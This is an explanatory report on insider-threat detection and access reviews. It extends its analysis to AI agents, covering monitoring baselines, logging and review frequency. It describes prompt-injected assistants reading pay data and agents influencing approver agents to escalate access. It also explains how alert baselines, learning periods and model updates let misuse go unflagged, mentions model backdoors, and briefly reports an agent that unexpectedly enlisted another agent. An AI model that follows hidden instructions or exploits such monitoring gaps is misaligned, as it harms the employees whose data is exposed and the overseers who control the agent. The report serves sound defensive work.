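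Exabeam also sells the method. Lin's earlier article reports that the company had seen alerts fall by as much as 30% to 50% in real environments, but it doesn't report how many attacks the software missed there. The method does little to reduce alerts for new employees, who have the most systems still to open for the first time. Exabeam leaves people with very few recorded accesses out of the calculation and keeps their alerts.

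### Independent tests of the same idea

Researchers without a product to sell have found that information about similar users helps. In *Model-based clustering and new edge modelling in large computer networks*, Metelli and Heard (2016) sorted users into groups with similar connections before estimating which new connections to expect, because behaviour that is odd in one group may be ordinary in another. In *On Bayesian new edge prediction and anomaly detection in computer networks*, Metelli and Heard (2019) used a later version of this approach to model real login data, and identified only some of the machines known to be compromised.

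Sanna Passino and colleagues tested how well a related method predicts new connections at Los Alamos. Given one new connection that occurred and one that did not, both chosen at random, the method rated the real one as more likely about 95% of the time. For the computers that people logged in from, adding facts about users and machines raised this figure from about 90% to 95%. Job title was the most useful fact about users, followed by location.

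Those facts also helped with new users, whom Exabeam's method leaves out. When the researchers predicted which computers new users would log in from, the figure rose from 73% to 93%. A company can use such facts on an employee's first day, because it knows that the new employee is, for example, an accountant before their first login.

The day of the week can also matter, since a login that is normal on a Tuesday may be strange on a Sunday, when the employee is not at work. Accounting for the laboratory's working calendar improved day-by-day prediction of new destinations from about 87% to 89%, though it made prediction across all connections slightly worse.

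These percentages measure how well a model ranks ordinary connections above ones that did not happen, not the share of alerts that would be correct. Even with a model that ranks connections extremely well, a company could receive far more false alarms than correct alerts.

Bowman and colleagues came closer to measuring that. Their software draws a network of users and machines and follows random paths through it. It gives each user and machine a list of numbers, with similar lists for those that often appear near each other on the paths. It then estimates how likely each login is and flags those below 10%. On the labelled Los Alamos data, the best version caught 635 of the 749 attack logins, or 85%, and raised 107,960 false alarms. It caught 93 more attack logins than the plain rule and raised 80% fewer false alarms.

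This is better evidence than Exabeam's, because people carried out the attack and the labels identify their logins. But it comes from one exercise in one network, and only about 0.6% of the alerts were for attack logins. The researchers then removed three kinds of alert: logins the software had already seen in training, logins with no user account, and alerts that shared no user or machine with any other alert. Together, these filters cut false alarms by nearly 40% and lost less than 1% of the attack logins. That would leave about 65,000 false alarms in 18 days, or 3,600 a day.

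The last filter relies on an intruder leaving a connected trail by moving from one machine to the next. A company mainly worried about HR records should be wary of discarding isolated alerts, because an employee who opens a single file about a colleague leaves no such trail.

### Explaining first accesses to hospital records

Hospitals especially need these methods because they cannot divide their data very finely. Medical students can change departments as often as once a week, and refusing a doctor access in an emergency could harm a patient. So hospitals usually let many more employees open a record than have a reason to, and look for misuse afterwards.

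Fabbri and LeFevre looked for the reason behind each access. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, the hospital's database already contains an explanation for why he opened her record. They wrote such explanations as database queries, each of which had to connect the patient to the particular employee who opened the record, so an appointment with someone else was not enough. They left any access the queries could not explain for people to check.

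These explanations covered more than 94% of all accesses, but most accesses were repeats, and "the same person opened this record before" counted as an explanation. The plain rule makes the same assumption when it ignores Dana's second visit to the refund database.

The results were much weaker for first accesses. Appointments, visits and documents that named the employee explained only about 11% of them. One reason is that an appointment names the doctor but not the nurses who work with the doctor. Another is that radiologists, pharmacists and other specialists often work on patients without an appointment.

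The researchers added records of laboratory tests, medication and radiology, which helped to explain the specialists' work. They also used the records each employee opened to infer who works together. Two employees who opened the same record counted as more closely connected if few others had viewed it. The researchers learned the groups and explanations from six days of logs and tested them on the seventh. In that test, direct links between employee and patient explained about 34% of first accesses, longer chains of events explained 51%, and chains that included the inferred groups explained 73%.

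The inferred groups worked better than the hospital's department codes. Doctors and nurses on the same team had different codes, while medical students shared one code but worked all over the hospital. A company that chooses Dana's peers from its organisation chart could make the same mistake, such as comparing her with the whole support department when she works every day with two developers and a lawyer.

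The groups can also explain accesses that they shouldn't. To measure this, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed in fake accesses made by pairing employees and patients at random. With data on appointments, visits and documents, about 93% of the accesses that one level of grouping explained were real. Adding test, medication and radiology records lowered this to 66%. Random pairs are easy to tell apart from real ones, because most employees have nothing to do with most patients. A nurse who looked up a neighbour on her own ward out of curiosity would be harder to catch, because her access would have a plausible explanation.

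The log also covered only a week. Some accesses that looked like first ones were repeats of accesses made before that week, and some appointments fell outside the period for which the researchers had data. With a longer log, some of the unexplained accesses might have turned out to be routine.

*Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) describes a study by Menon and colleagues that applied the film-recommendation idea to hospital records. The study compared the patients an employee viewed with those viewed by similar employees, and showed promise at finding outliers. But it used past data from a single site and left out the time of day and the employee's organisation. Fabbri and LeFevre's approach is more practical for an analyst than a score, because a person can check a statement such as "Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave on 3 January".

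### When harmful accesses are rare

All these methods have to find a few harmful accesses among a great many harmless ones. Suppose the invented company's software records 10,000 first accesses a month and five of them are harmful. Suppose also that peer prediction suppresses half of the legitimate alerts and none of the harmful ones, and that only 200 of the first accesses, including all five harmful ones, are to sensitive systems. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, the monthly figures are:

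| What raises an alert | Legitimate alerts | Harmful accesses found | Precision | Analysts' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every first access | 9,995 | 5 | 0.05% | 1,667 hours |
| Every first access, with peer prediction | about 4,998 | 5 | 0.1% | 834 hours |
| First access to a sensitive system | 195 | 5 | 2.5% | 33 hours |
| First access to a sensitive system, with peer prediction | about 98 | 5 | 4.9% | 17 hours |

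In the second row, peer prediction saves more than 800 hours but still leaves enough work for about five full-time analysts. Restricting the alerts to sensitive systems reduces the work to less than a week's work for one person. With both measures, about 95% of alerts are still false, but only about five arrive each working day, which is few enough for someone to check properly.

The company should therefore decide which systems are sensitive before it buys software to predict what colleagues do. Microsoft's guidance for Sentinel includes a simple rule that raises an alert when someone outside the IT department uses a named high-value machine. The rule needs only the machine's name and an up-to-date list of who works in which department, so it works without a baseline. Sentinel can also show whether an action is new for the user, uncommon among their peers or uncommon in the whole organisation,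 which helps an analyst decide what to do with an alert.

The gain depends on the list being complete. If two of the five harmful accesses were to a shared folder that nobody had marked as sensitive, analysts would find only the other three, and precision would fall from 2.5% to 1.5%. Access to a salary spreadsheet attached to a support ticket would also be missed, because the ticket system is not on the list.

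The last row also assumes that peer prediction works as well on sensitive systems as on others, but Exabeam did not report results for sensitive systems separately. Few people use the pay system, so the software has fewer colleagues to learn from and may suppress fewer than half of the legitimate alerts. If it also suppressed one harmful access, precision would be about 3.9%, and the company would miss a fifth of the harmful accesses to save 16 hours of work. For a list this short, it may be better to use the prediction only to decide which alerts to read first.

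## What changes when the account being watched belongs to an agent?

In the tests of first-access alerts, most accounts belonged to one person or one machine throughout. An agent's account may exist for five minutes, or it may serve 300 people at once. The basic rule, which raises an alert when an account opens something for the first time, fails in both cases. A five-minute account has so little history that almost everything it opens raises an alert, while an account serving 300 people may have already opened so much that an unusual request from one of them raises none.

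### Identities that are too short-lived or too widely shared

Suppose the invented company gives its assistant a new identity for every task, and each of the 300 users asks two questions a day. That creates 600 identities a day, each with no access history, so the rule raises at least 600 alerts a day. If the software has a one-week learning period, it raises none, because each identity expires before the week is over.

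The company can avoid this by giving the agent a stable identity and recording the task separately. OpenAI treats an agent's identity as a combination of parts, including its software, the running program, the task and the session. The credential can then change with every task while the history stays attached to the agent. Any helper agents that the agent starts need a link to it, or each will begin with an empty history.

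But a stable identity that everyone shares soon uses up its alerts. Suppose the company lets the assistant answer employees' questions about their own pay, and each of the 300 users has a 1% chance of asking one in any given week. If they ask independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

So there is a 95% chance that at least one of the assistant's 300 users makes a legitimate request that touches pay data within the first week. Either the learning period suppresses the first-access alert or security staff dismiss it, and pay data becomes part of the baseline. If an attacker gets the assistant to look up salaries a week later, no alert follows. A 90-day window does not help, because the alert would return only if no user asked about pay for 90 days.

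### Recording the person and the task as well

The company can instead apply the rule to combinations:

alert if (agent, person, task type, resource) ∉ {combinations recorded in the last W days}

If hidden text makes the assistant open pay data while answering Dana's leave question, the combination is (assistant, Dana, leave question, pay data). This is new even if 100 colleagues have asked about pay and Dana asked about her own pay last week, because her earlier question was a different type of task. The rule also helps with Ruth, who regularly opens health notes for her job. The first time the assistant opens them while summarising absences for her, the rule triggers an alert.

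The drawback is that each combination of user, task type and kind of resource has much less history. If the company distinguishes eight kinds of resource, the assistant's plain history has only eight possible entries, but with 300 people and ten task types there are 24,000 combinations, and most will stay empty. The 300 users together ask about pay roughly 156 times a year, and about 88% of those requests come from someone who has not asked in the previous 90 days, so pay questions alone would cause about 137 false alarms a year instead of one.

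The company can reduce the work by first checking only the combination of task type and resource. There are just 80 combinations, and the common ones soon occur in normal work. Staff should look immediately at the first leave question that touches pay data, no matter who asked it. Dana's first pay question can go on a lower-priority list, where software can compare her with her colleagues. However, the broader check also raises an alert only on first access. If one question about unpaid leave legitimately needs pay data, later leave questions can open pay data without an urgent alert. If the company knows that leave questions never need pay data, the HR system should refuse the request.

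*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proposes building a baseline from the early part of a piece of work instead of from months of history. Software records which kinds of tools, actions and data the agent uses in that early part, then flags a risky addition, such as sharing data outside the company, unless someone has approved a wider scope. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales file and searches customer records, but then opens a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown in a large Slack channel. The last two steps go beyond the earlier pattern. If the agent had opened the pay table first, though, the table would have become part of the baseline. Mishra and Sharad did not measure how many of the alerts would be correct.

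The task type must also come from a reliable source, since a manipulated agent could label its own task a "pay question". Mishra and Sharad treat the agent's own labels as untrusted hints and rely on a gateway, software between the agent and its tools, to attach the important fields.

Even with accurate labels, misuse won't trigger a first-access alert if the same combination of agent, person, task type and resource has occurred before. Suppose Ruth's quarterly pay audit covers 120 people, but the assistant reads all 2,000 pay records. The combination is the same as last time, so there is no alert. The company needs a limit on the number of records the assistant can read, or a credential that covers only those 120 people.

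### No job title, office hours or fixed habits

In the Los Alamos research, job title was the most useful fact about users for predicting new connections. An agent has no job title and may be the only one of its kind in the company, so the software may have no peers to compare it with. Microsoft notes that agents can gain access without an interactive session and without the device, location and extra login checks that help companies judge human users. If Dana logged in from a data centre at 3 a.m., it would be suspicious, but an agent may do so every night.

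An agent also doesn't behave like a conventional program. A payroll script reads the same tables every month, so if it reads a new one, that is a strong warning sign. An agent may use different tools for the same request on different days. In *The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep*, Sharad, who works for Splunk, a company that sells monitoring software, warns that judging agents by human standards could produce many false positives, while judging them as automation could miss real problems.

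An agent's behavior can also change suddenly when the company replaces its model, as happened with the Anthropic agent that asked another agent for a code repair. An alert for new systems would probably have missed that request, because the agent already used Slack and only the recipient was new. Clinton had expected the company's monitoring to reveal anything unusual within minutes, but he describes his team reviewing the logs afterwards to see how the agent had reached its decision.

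After an agent is updated, the company can keep the old baseline and investigate alerts about the agent's new behavior, or start a new baseline, which treats whatever the new version does during the learning period as normal. A safer approach is to run the new version on old tasks in a test environment first and check any resources it uses that the previous version did not.

Agent software may not keep the necessary records. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that current frameworks for deploying agents lack baselines that persist across sessions. It also points out that if an attacker has planted a backdoor in the model itself, the agent behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, which better records would not change.

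### Should the alert inform, hold or block?

Because agents work quickly, an alert that only informs staff may come too late. Suppose the assistant has been given access to 2,000 disciplinary files by mistake and reads one a second, while an employee with the same access reads one a minute. These rates are assumptions, and an agent could be much faster if a single call returned many files. The number read before someone stops the access is:

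files read = the smaller of (files within reach, rate × response time)

| Response to the first access | Files the agent reads | Files the employee reads |
|---|---|---|
| Inform staff, who stop it after 5 minutes | 300 | 5 |
| Inform staff, who stop it after 30 minutes | 1,800 | 30 |
| Inform staff, who stop it after 48 hours | All 2,000 | 960, in two eight-hour days |
| Hold the request for approval | 0 unless someone approves it | 0 unless someone approves it |
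| Block the request | 0 | 0 |

The agent would read all 2,000 files in about 33 minutes, so a response that starts later than that can't reduce how many it reads.

Microsoft sells a login-monitoring product, Entra ID Protection, with an alert called "Unfamiliar resource access" for agents that use resources they don't usually access. In May 2026, all the product's agent alerts were "offline", meaning that the system evaluated activity after it happened. Microsoft says offline detections can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for real-time ones. A policy managed by Microsoft can automatically block agents that the service rates as high-risk, but an offline detection can trigger that block only after the first access.

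Blocking or holding the request prevents the first read but interrupts legitimate work. Under the rule for combinations, the invented company would refuse or delay about 137 legitimate pay questions a year. Blocking makes sense when no legitimate task needs the data, such as when an agent answering a leave question requests disciplinary letters. Holding is better suited to unusual requests for other sensitive HR data, and an alert alone to data whose disclosure would do little harm.

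OpenAI recommends pausing a task that exceeds its original scope and showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the resource and the destination. The quickest reviewer is often the person who assigned the task. Ruth can tell that her absence summary doesn't need health notes, provided she reads the approval prompt. But if she might be misusing the agent, a second person, such as the owner of the data, should also have to approve the request.

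To stop an agent, staff also need to be able to both end its task and revoke its credentials. OpenAI warns that another service may still hold a valid token after the task ends, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. Clinton describes a switch in Claude Cowork that disables connectors for every user at once, including in active sessions. Administrators can also remove access for one group or disable write operations on one connector, which disrupts other users less.

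Companies usually take far longer to contain misuse by insiders. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) found that containment took 67 days on average, down from 81 the year before, and that only 13% of incidents were contained in under 30 days. The study is based on interviews with 8,750 IT and security practitioners at 354 organisations that had each had at least one serious insider incident. It covers careless employees, malicious ones and outsiders using stolen credentials.

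Clinton cites the 67 days to argue that responses that take days are too slow for agents. His argument is reasonable, but the figure does not measure how long staff take to answer an alert or describe incidents caused by agents. DTEX, which sells behaviour monitoring, sponsored the study. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026) reports that nearly half of respondents had little or no visibility into agents' activity, and only 19% classified AI agents as equivalent to human insiders.

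A language model could read alerts faster than staff, but it may dismiss real attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this in a simulated company. The models took 0.9 to 6 seconds per alert and dismissed 90% of the false positives they saw, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. When fixed rules sent the most serious alerts directly to analysts, the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it in three simulations, but it dismissed four attacks in three new simulations.

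### What the log has to record

All these checks depend on a log that identifies the agent, the person and the task. OpenAI's guide gives a minimum list of what to collect. Clinton describes what Claude Cowork sends to a company's monitoring system whenever the agent calls a tool. The two correspond roughly as follows:

| Minimum to collect | Claude Cowork's tool-call stream |
|---|---|
| Who started the work, which agent acted and on what task | User identity and session context |
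| Relevant context and policy, with sensitive content reduced | Prompt content, included by default |
| The tool action and its destination | Tool name, MCP server and parameters |
| Approvals and decisions to allow or refuse | No field listed |
| The result and its material effect | Success or failure, and duration |
| A link to existing security records | Delivery to the company's own monitoring system |

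A call marked "success" could have returned one pay record or 2,000, so the company may have to get that number from the HR system's log. A session can also cover more than one task type, such as when Dana asks about both leave and tickets.

The stream can become another copy of sensitive data. If Dana asks whether her medical treatment counts as sick leave, security staff may see her question. Clinton advises companies to settle privacy and retention questions before turning on the stream. OpenAI recommends keeping references and records of decisions while minimising private content.

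The identity fields matter because software that recognises agents only by their behaviour can mistake other programs for them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this on one Windows workstation with 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads. Some agents had a twin, the same program connected to a service that was not AI. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin as an agent. The paper's own detector, which also used the identity of the remote service, flagged none. The test is too small to estimate error rates at a real company, but it shows why an installer or an administrator's script can look just like an agent.

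Even a credential that names both the agent and its user, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) also recommends, may not show who started a task when agents pass work to each other. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example in which Agent A asks Agent B for help, and the log records B's request for sensitive data but not that A started the task. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. They caution that the sample may not be representative.

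Actions from two tasks for the same person can also be hard to tell apart in a log. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to summarise tickets and prepare a sales report at the same time. Mishra and Sharad prove that the same log can fit more than one way of dividing the actions between the two tasks. The gateway can prevent this by attaching a shared identifier to every action in one piece of work, including actions by helper agents.

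In a simulation with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, the two researchers compared grouping actions by the gateway's identifier with grouping them by ordinary technical trace identifiers. In two of three workflows, the trace identifiers recovered a median of only 4% to 6% of the actions that belonged together. The gateway's identifier recovered all of them by design, but only for actions that passed through the gateway. In a small trial, the extra fields added 247 bytes to each log entry and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Both researchers work for Splunk, a Cisco subsidiary that would benefit if companies kept more detailed logs.

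### What security firms sell as behaviour analytics for agents

Exabeam, the company behind the peer-prediction method, now sells "Agent Behavior Analytics". Willbanks (2026), in *Why AI Agents Behave Like Insiders in the Agentic Enterprise*, says the product builds baselines from sequences of actions as well as single ones. In her example, an assistant that normally summarises source code for a developer opens code repositories for the first time, calls new services and sends data out. Each step might have an innocent explanation, but together they deserve attention. Willbanks works in product marketing at Exabeam and gives no detection or false positive rates.

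Splunk makes the more modest claim that its existing methods also work for agents. Sharad describes a training session in which Splunk Behavioral Analytics catches a simulated attack by an agent. The session shows that the product can detect one prepared case, but Sharad gives no figures for how often it misses attacks or raises false alarms.

Microsoft claimed in November 2025 that new indicators in its Insider Risk Management product "enable precise detection" of risky agents. The documentation for its separate Entra alerts gives no accuracy figures. According to that documentation, if an analyst chooses "Confirm safe", the baseline adjusts so that the system avoids flagging similar activity in future, while "Dismiss risk" lets the system keep flagging it. For an assistant that 300 people share, one careless "Confirm safe" could suppress later warnings about other users.

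Customers also need to check which agents the product covers. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* tells administrators to add each agent to a policy, because an agent that isn't in any policy generates no risk signal. However, *Insider risk management for risky agents*, also from Microsoft, describes a policy that automatically covers agents hosted on Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry. Microsoft expected to finish rolling it out by late April 2026. Companies should not assume that this policy covers agents from other suppliers.

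Searches of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no independent test of any of these products, though one may have appeared elsewhere. The closest substitute is Canale's simulation of 200 people and 23 software services, but none of the watched accounts belonged to an AI agent. Software that learned normal behaviour and flagged new combinations or unusual volumes found 56% of attacks, but also raised 317 false positives a day. With a limit of ten false positives a day, it found 7% of attacks.

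Combining warnings about linked people, devices and services worked much better. A system that did this and used tuned rules found 71% of attacks within the same limit. This gives some support to Willbanks's argument for judging actions together. But the simulation had nearly perfect logs, and Canale describes its positive results as best cases. On real login records from Los Alamos, which lacked those links, his systems found the staged attackers within the limit only once.

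A company considering one of these products can test it on the agents it already has. It could mix a few forbidden requests into ordinary tasks, then count how many the product catches, how many false alarms it raises and how many files each agent reads before staff respond. Repeating the test after a model change would show whether the baseline still works.

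## What does an access review check, and does it find excess access?

An alert can only report something that has already happened. If the invented company's assistant is allowed to read disciplinary letters but never opens one, even a perfect monitoring product will raise no alert, and a hidden instruction could still exploit the permission later. An access review looks for such permissions whether or not anyone has used them.

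### The steps of a review

A complete review of the assistant's account would go like this:

1. The company lists its accounts, including those of agents.
2. It names an owner for each account, who knows what the account is for and answers for it.
3. It lists the account's permissions, including those that come through groups and roles.
4. It compares them with the access log to see which ones the account has used.
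5. The owner decides whether to keep, reduce or remove each permission, and records the reason.
6. An administrator carries out the removals.
7. Someone checks that the removals worked.

An access review can miss AI agents if it covers only employees. The University of Utah's *Access Reviews* describes a process in which managers confirm or revoke their employees' access to a list of applications every four months. The process currently covers only employees, so an agent's service account would not appear on a manager's list. OpenAI recommends keeping an inventory of all agents, including those in pilot projects, that records each agent's owner, its business purpose, what it can reach and what actions it can take.

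The later steps often involve several people. In GitLab's *Access Review Procedure*, the software company's security compliance team runs the review, each system's owner validates the permissions, and system owners and IT staff remove access. A decision can get lost between them, so the last step, confirming the removal, matters. The simplest test for the assistant is to request a pay record with its own credential and see whether the HR system refuses. OpenAI also advises checking earlier credentials and any work the agent has passed on.

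### Granted, used and needed

Comparing permissions with the log gives a quick list of candidates for removal:

unused = permissions granted − permissions used in the last W days

But the purpose of a review is to remove permissions that the work doesn't require, and the log doesn't show what the work requires. For the assistant, there are four cases:

| | Used in the last 90 days | Not used in the last 90 days |
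|---|---|---|
| The work requires it | Read leave balances: keep | Read leave carried over from last year, which staff ask about every January: keep |
| The work doesn't require it | Read disciplinary letters: remove, and find out why the assistant opened them | Read pay data: remove |

A reviewer who relied on the log alone would get two of the four wrong. A permission for a yearly report looks unnecessary for most of the year, and an excess permission looks necessary as soon as someone misuses it. Kern and colleagues point out both problems in a literature survey that is part of Groll's doctoral dissertation (2025).

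The comparison can also miss a permission that is too broad. If the HR system has only one permission for reading records, and the assistant uses it all day to look up leave balances, the log shows only that the permission is in constant use, so the reviewer has to check which fields the assistant read. Refused requests are also worth checking. Kern and colleagues note that frequent refusals can indicate a missing permission, but with an agent they may also mean it keeps trying to do something outside its job.

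### What an agent's review has to add

Dana's manager knows what she does and would notice if her job changed. An agent's job can change without anyone telling its owner, so the reviewer needs a record of how the agent worked at the last review. At the invented company, a comparison might turn up these changes:

| What to compare | What has changed since the last review | What the reviewer does |
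|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Team leaders now use the assistant to draft warning letters | Decides whether this is part of its job before granting anything for it |
| Tools | An update to the HR connector added a tool that edits records | Blocks the tool |
| People served | 40 contractors have joined the 300 employees | Checks that the HR system applies each contractor's own limits |
| Model version | The supplier has released a new model and the company has switched to it | Runs old tasks again and compares what the agent opens |
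| Other agents | The assistant can now message the agent that handles access requests | Reviews the two agents together |

Only the second row would necessarily appear in a list of permissions. The number of people an assistant serves matters most when it uses its own service account and nothing checks the user's permissions. A new model belongs in the table because it can use existing permissions in new ways, as Anthropic's incident-response agent did when it got another agent to write code.

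If an agent works under Ruth's login, whoever reviews her account should know this, because access to all health notes may be reasonable for her but too much for software acting on her behalf.

### When one agent can approve another's access

Suppose an access agent at the invented company approves routine requests for folders and systems but can't open any HR records itself. The assistant can submit requests and send messages to other agents. Each agent's permissions look harmless, but together they create a route to the pay data. A hidden instruction can get the assistant to request access with a convincing reason, and the access agent can approve it. A reviewer who checks one permission at a time would find nothing to remove.

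Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes also reviewing the links between agents. He draws a graph with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can influence the second and their permissions span areas of the company far enough apart for the influence to matter. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other can read, or if the two can communicate directly.

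To measure that distance, Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at level 0, divisions at level 1, departments at level 2 and teams at level 3:

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the level of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. In his example, Finance and Engineering belong to the same division, so D is 1. With F at 1.75, a sensitive resource in Finance and one in Engineering are 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875 apart. Two such resources in the same finance team are 1.75 × 1/128, or about 0.014, apart. The company chooses a threshold, 0.21875 in the example, and the graph leaves out links below it.

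An agent's full reach then includes the permissions of every agent it can influence, directly or through others:

full reach = the agent's own permissions ∪ the permissions of all agents it can influence

Parisel looks for three dangerous patterns. In the first, an agent can influence another agent and also approve that other agent's access. In the second, an agent can influence the agent that approves its access, as the assistant can. In the third, a chain of influence connects areas that the company wants to keep apart, such as a test environment and a production system. He treats an agent that can approve its own access as a separate problem.

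In his worked example, one agent writes evidence to a queue, and a second agent reads it before deciding whether to release data to the first. The first agent can therefore influence a decision about its own access. Each agent can write to a queue that the other reads, but only the link from the first agent to the second is long enough to appear in the graph.

The method is cautious, so many of the links it finds will be harmless. It assumes that any two agents that communicate directly can influence each other, and it counts every permission an influenced agent has, even if the first agent could never get it to use them. There are also many links to check, since 50 agents form 2,450 ordered pairs. Parisel presents a theory with one constructed example, so nobody knows how many real problems the method would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

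The threshold can also hide the most important case at the invented company. Leave balances, pay data and health notes are close together in the tree because they all belong to HR. If two agents work only with HR data and one can approve the other's access to health notes, a threshold set at the boundary between departments would leave out that link. The reviewer should therefore check whether each agent can approve any access or influence whoever approves it, regardless of the distances in the tree.

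### How often do the rules require a review?

PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment card data, requires them to review all user accounts at least once every six months (requirement 7.2.4 of version 4.0.1, as it appears in Cloudaware's *7.2.4 All user accounts and related access privileges*). They must check that each person's access suits their job and correct any that doesn't, and management must acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. According to myctrl.tools, the rule covers vendors' accounts and has been mandatory since the end of March 2025, but separate requirements apply to application and system accounts.

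Under Requirement 7.2.5.1, reproduced in Cloudaware's *7.2.5.1 All access by application and system accounts and related access privileges*, a company uses its own risk analysis to decide how often to review application and system accounts. According to WithPCI, a guide to the standard, assessors examine that analysis and the results of past reviews, so the company can't simply pick a convenient interval. WithPCI recommends a review every six months, but the requirement itself sets no fixed interval.

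Which rule applies to an agent is a matter of interpretation. Revilla, the founder of the payment software project jPOS, points out in an article written with an AI assistant that the standard dates from June 2024 and does not address agents. Delinea's *PCI DSS 4.0.1 and identity security compliance* places agents under the rules for application and system accounts. Delinea sells products for managing such accounts, but its reading makes sense for an agent with a service account. If an agent uses Dana's login, the six-month rule covers her account, although a reviewer who checks only whether her access suits her job could overlook the agent. The PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes the standard, also mentions agents in its high-level *AI Principles Securing the Use of AI in Payment Environments*.

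The EU's 2024 technical standards under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, require financial firms to update access rights whenever a change makes this necessary. Firms must also update them at least every six months for systems that support critical or important functions, and at least once a year for other systems. The rule covers generic accounts as well as those of individual users. An agent's service account probably counts as generic, but the regulation doesn't mention agents.

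SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, is binding on US federal agencies and voluntary for most companies. It lets each organisation decide how often to review access. Control AC-2, on managing accounts, covers service accounts, so its reviews include an agent's account. Control AC-6(7) covers reviews of privileges, but only for the roles or classes of users the organisation selects. If an organisation selects only its human administrators, these reviews will leave out its agents.

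### Weekly checks, formal reviews and changes

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* gives more specific advice, recommending two kinds of review. In the first, software continually compares each agent's permissions with its recorded activity, and staff go through the findings every week, starting with the most serious. The second is a separate, formal review in which people consider what the software can't determine, such as whether an unused permission is needed for upcoming work or whether someone expected a recent change. They record their findings and sign off each review.

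AWS recommends basing the frequency of formal reviews on risk but does not specify an interval. Agents with broad permissions, write access to production data or tools that can make changes need frequent reviews, while low-risk agents that only provide information need fewer. AWS lists annual reviews and a single schedule for all agents among common mistakes. It sells the monitoring tools it recommends, but companies could follow its advice with other software.

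An assistant that can read HR records doesn't belong in the low-risk group, even if it only answers questions, because nobody can undo a disclosure. A company that judged risk mainly by write access might put it there by mistake.

OpenAI recommends a new review whenever an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new execution environment that could change its impact. An agent can gain autonomy without gaining permissions. For example, if the company lets the assistant send ticket replies that Dana used to approve, a mistake can now reach the customer unchecked. An outside supplier can also change what an agent can do. In OpenAI's example, an update lets a read-only connector write data. OpenAI advises blocking the new action until its owner has reviewed it.

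OpenAI also wants companies to test tools in combination, since each may pass a review by itself.

These reviews depend on someone noticing the change. AWS recommends software that alerts the security team as soon as someone modifies an agent's permissions. Such software would detect a new role for the assistant, but it probably wouldn't detect that team leaders had started using it for warning letters.

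### Do reviewers find the excess?

Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed people about reviewing other people's permissions. They found that reviewers struggle with the number of permissions, their technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, mistakes and exceptional cases. To decide well, a reviewer has to understand the user's job and access history as well as the permission itself.

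The researchers then designed a review screen to account for this and compared it with two commercial systems in a test with 340 participants. The new screen made reviewers more efficient in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another. Better software can save reviewers time without making their decisions much more accurate.

In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) measured how much excess access remains after a review. They gave 102 participants, mostly students of business informatics and IT security, a one-page document explaining what each team in an invented marketing department did, and asked them to review the department's 160 permissions. Half of these were excessive. After the review, 21.6% of the remaining permissions were excessive, which means participants removed roughly three quarters of the excessive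 permissions on average, along with about nine of the 80 legitimate ones.

This task was easier than most real reviews. Participants had all the information they needed, finished in 22 minutes on average, and didn't have to worry about annoying a colleague. They still approved too many permissions. Those who saw no preselected answer approved 57.8%, when the correct figure was 50%.

Two other groups saw a choice already selected for every permission, "accept" in one group and "reject" in the other. Both finished faster than the group without a preselection. The "reject" group removed 77 permissions on average, compared with 68 in the group without a preselection, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups. With 34 people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

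It also offers a rare measurement of automatic approval. One participant accepted all 160 permissions, and another rejected all of them. The six participants who took six minutes or less averaged 77% accuracy, compared with 91% for all participants. Otherwise, participants who took longer did not make better decisions. Baumer and colleagues suggest asking a second person to check unusually fast reviews. Requiring a written reason may not help, since one expert they interviewed had tried this and a reviewer entered question marks in every field.

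The best evidence from a real company comes from a 2021 study in Groll's dissertation. A European organisation with more than 15,000 employees provided the results of one quarterly review, in which 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make:

| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the permission | 67,116 | 93.9% |
| Remove it | 887 | 1.2% |
| No decision | 3,461 | 4.8% |

A low removal rate could mean that reviewers approved almost everything without looking, or that earlier reviews had already removed most of the excess. Baumer and colleagues asked ten experts what share of access is excessive in medium-sized and large organisations, and the average estimate was 22.8%. If that share applied to this company, about 16,300 permissions would have been excessive, and the review would have removed at most 5.4% of them. But the experts were estimating for organisations in general, and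 nobody checked the figure against this company's permissions.

Groll and his colleagues found confirmed mistakes. Their software learned from each reviewer's decisions and predicted what the other reviewers would have decided in the same case. It gave more weight to reviewers with experience of similar cases, and flagged an approval if less than 60% of the weighted vote supported it. In one application with 34,744 approvals, it flagged 33, and the researchers and company experts confirmed that 30 were wrong. The low threshold kept the list short enough to check by hand, so the number of mistakes it missed is unknown.

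In one case, two employees had left the company in the previous month. Their manager knew and marked their permissions for removal, but a system administrator who didn't know approved four of their other permissions. Reviewers made other mistakes by deciding too quickly or apparently pressing the wrong button.

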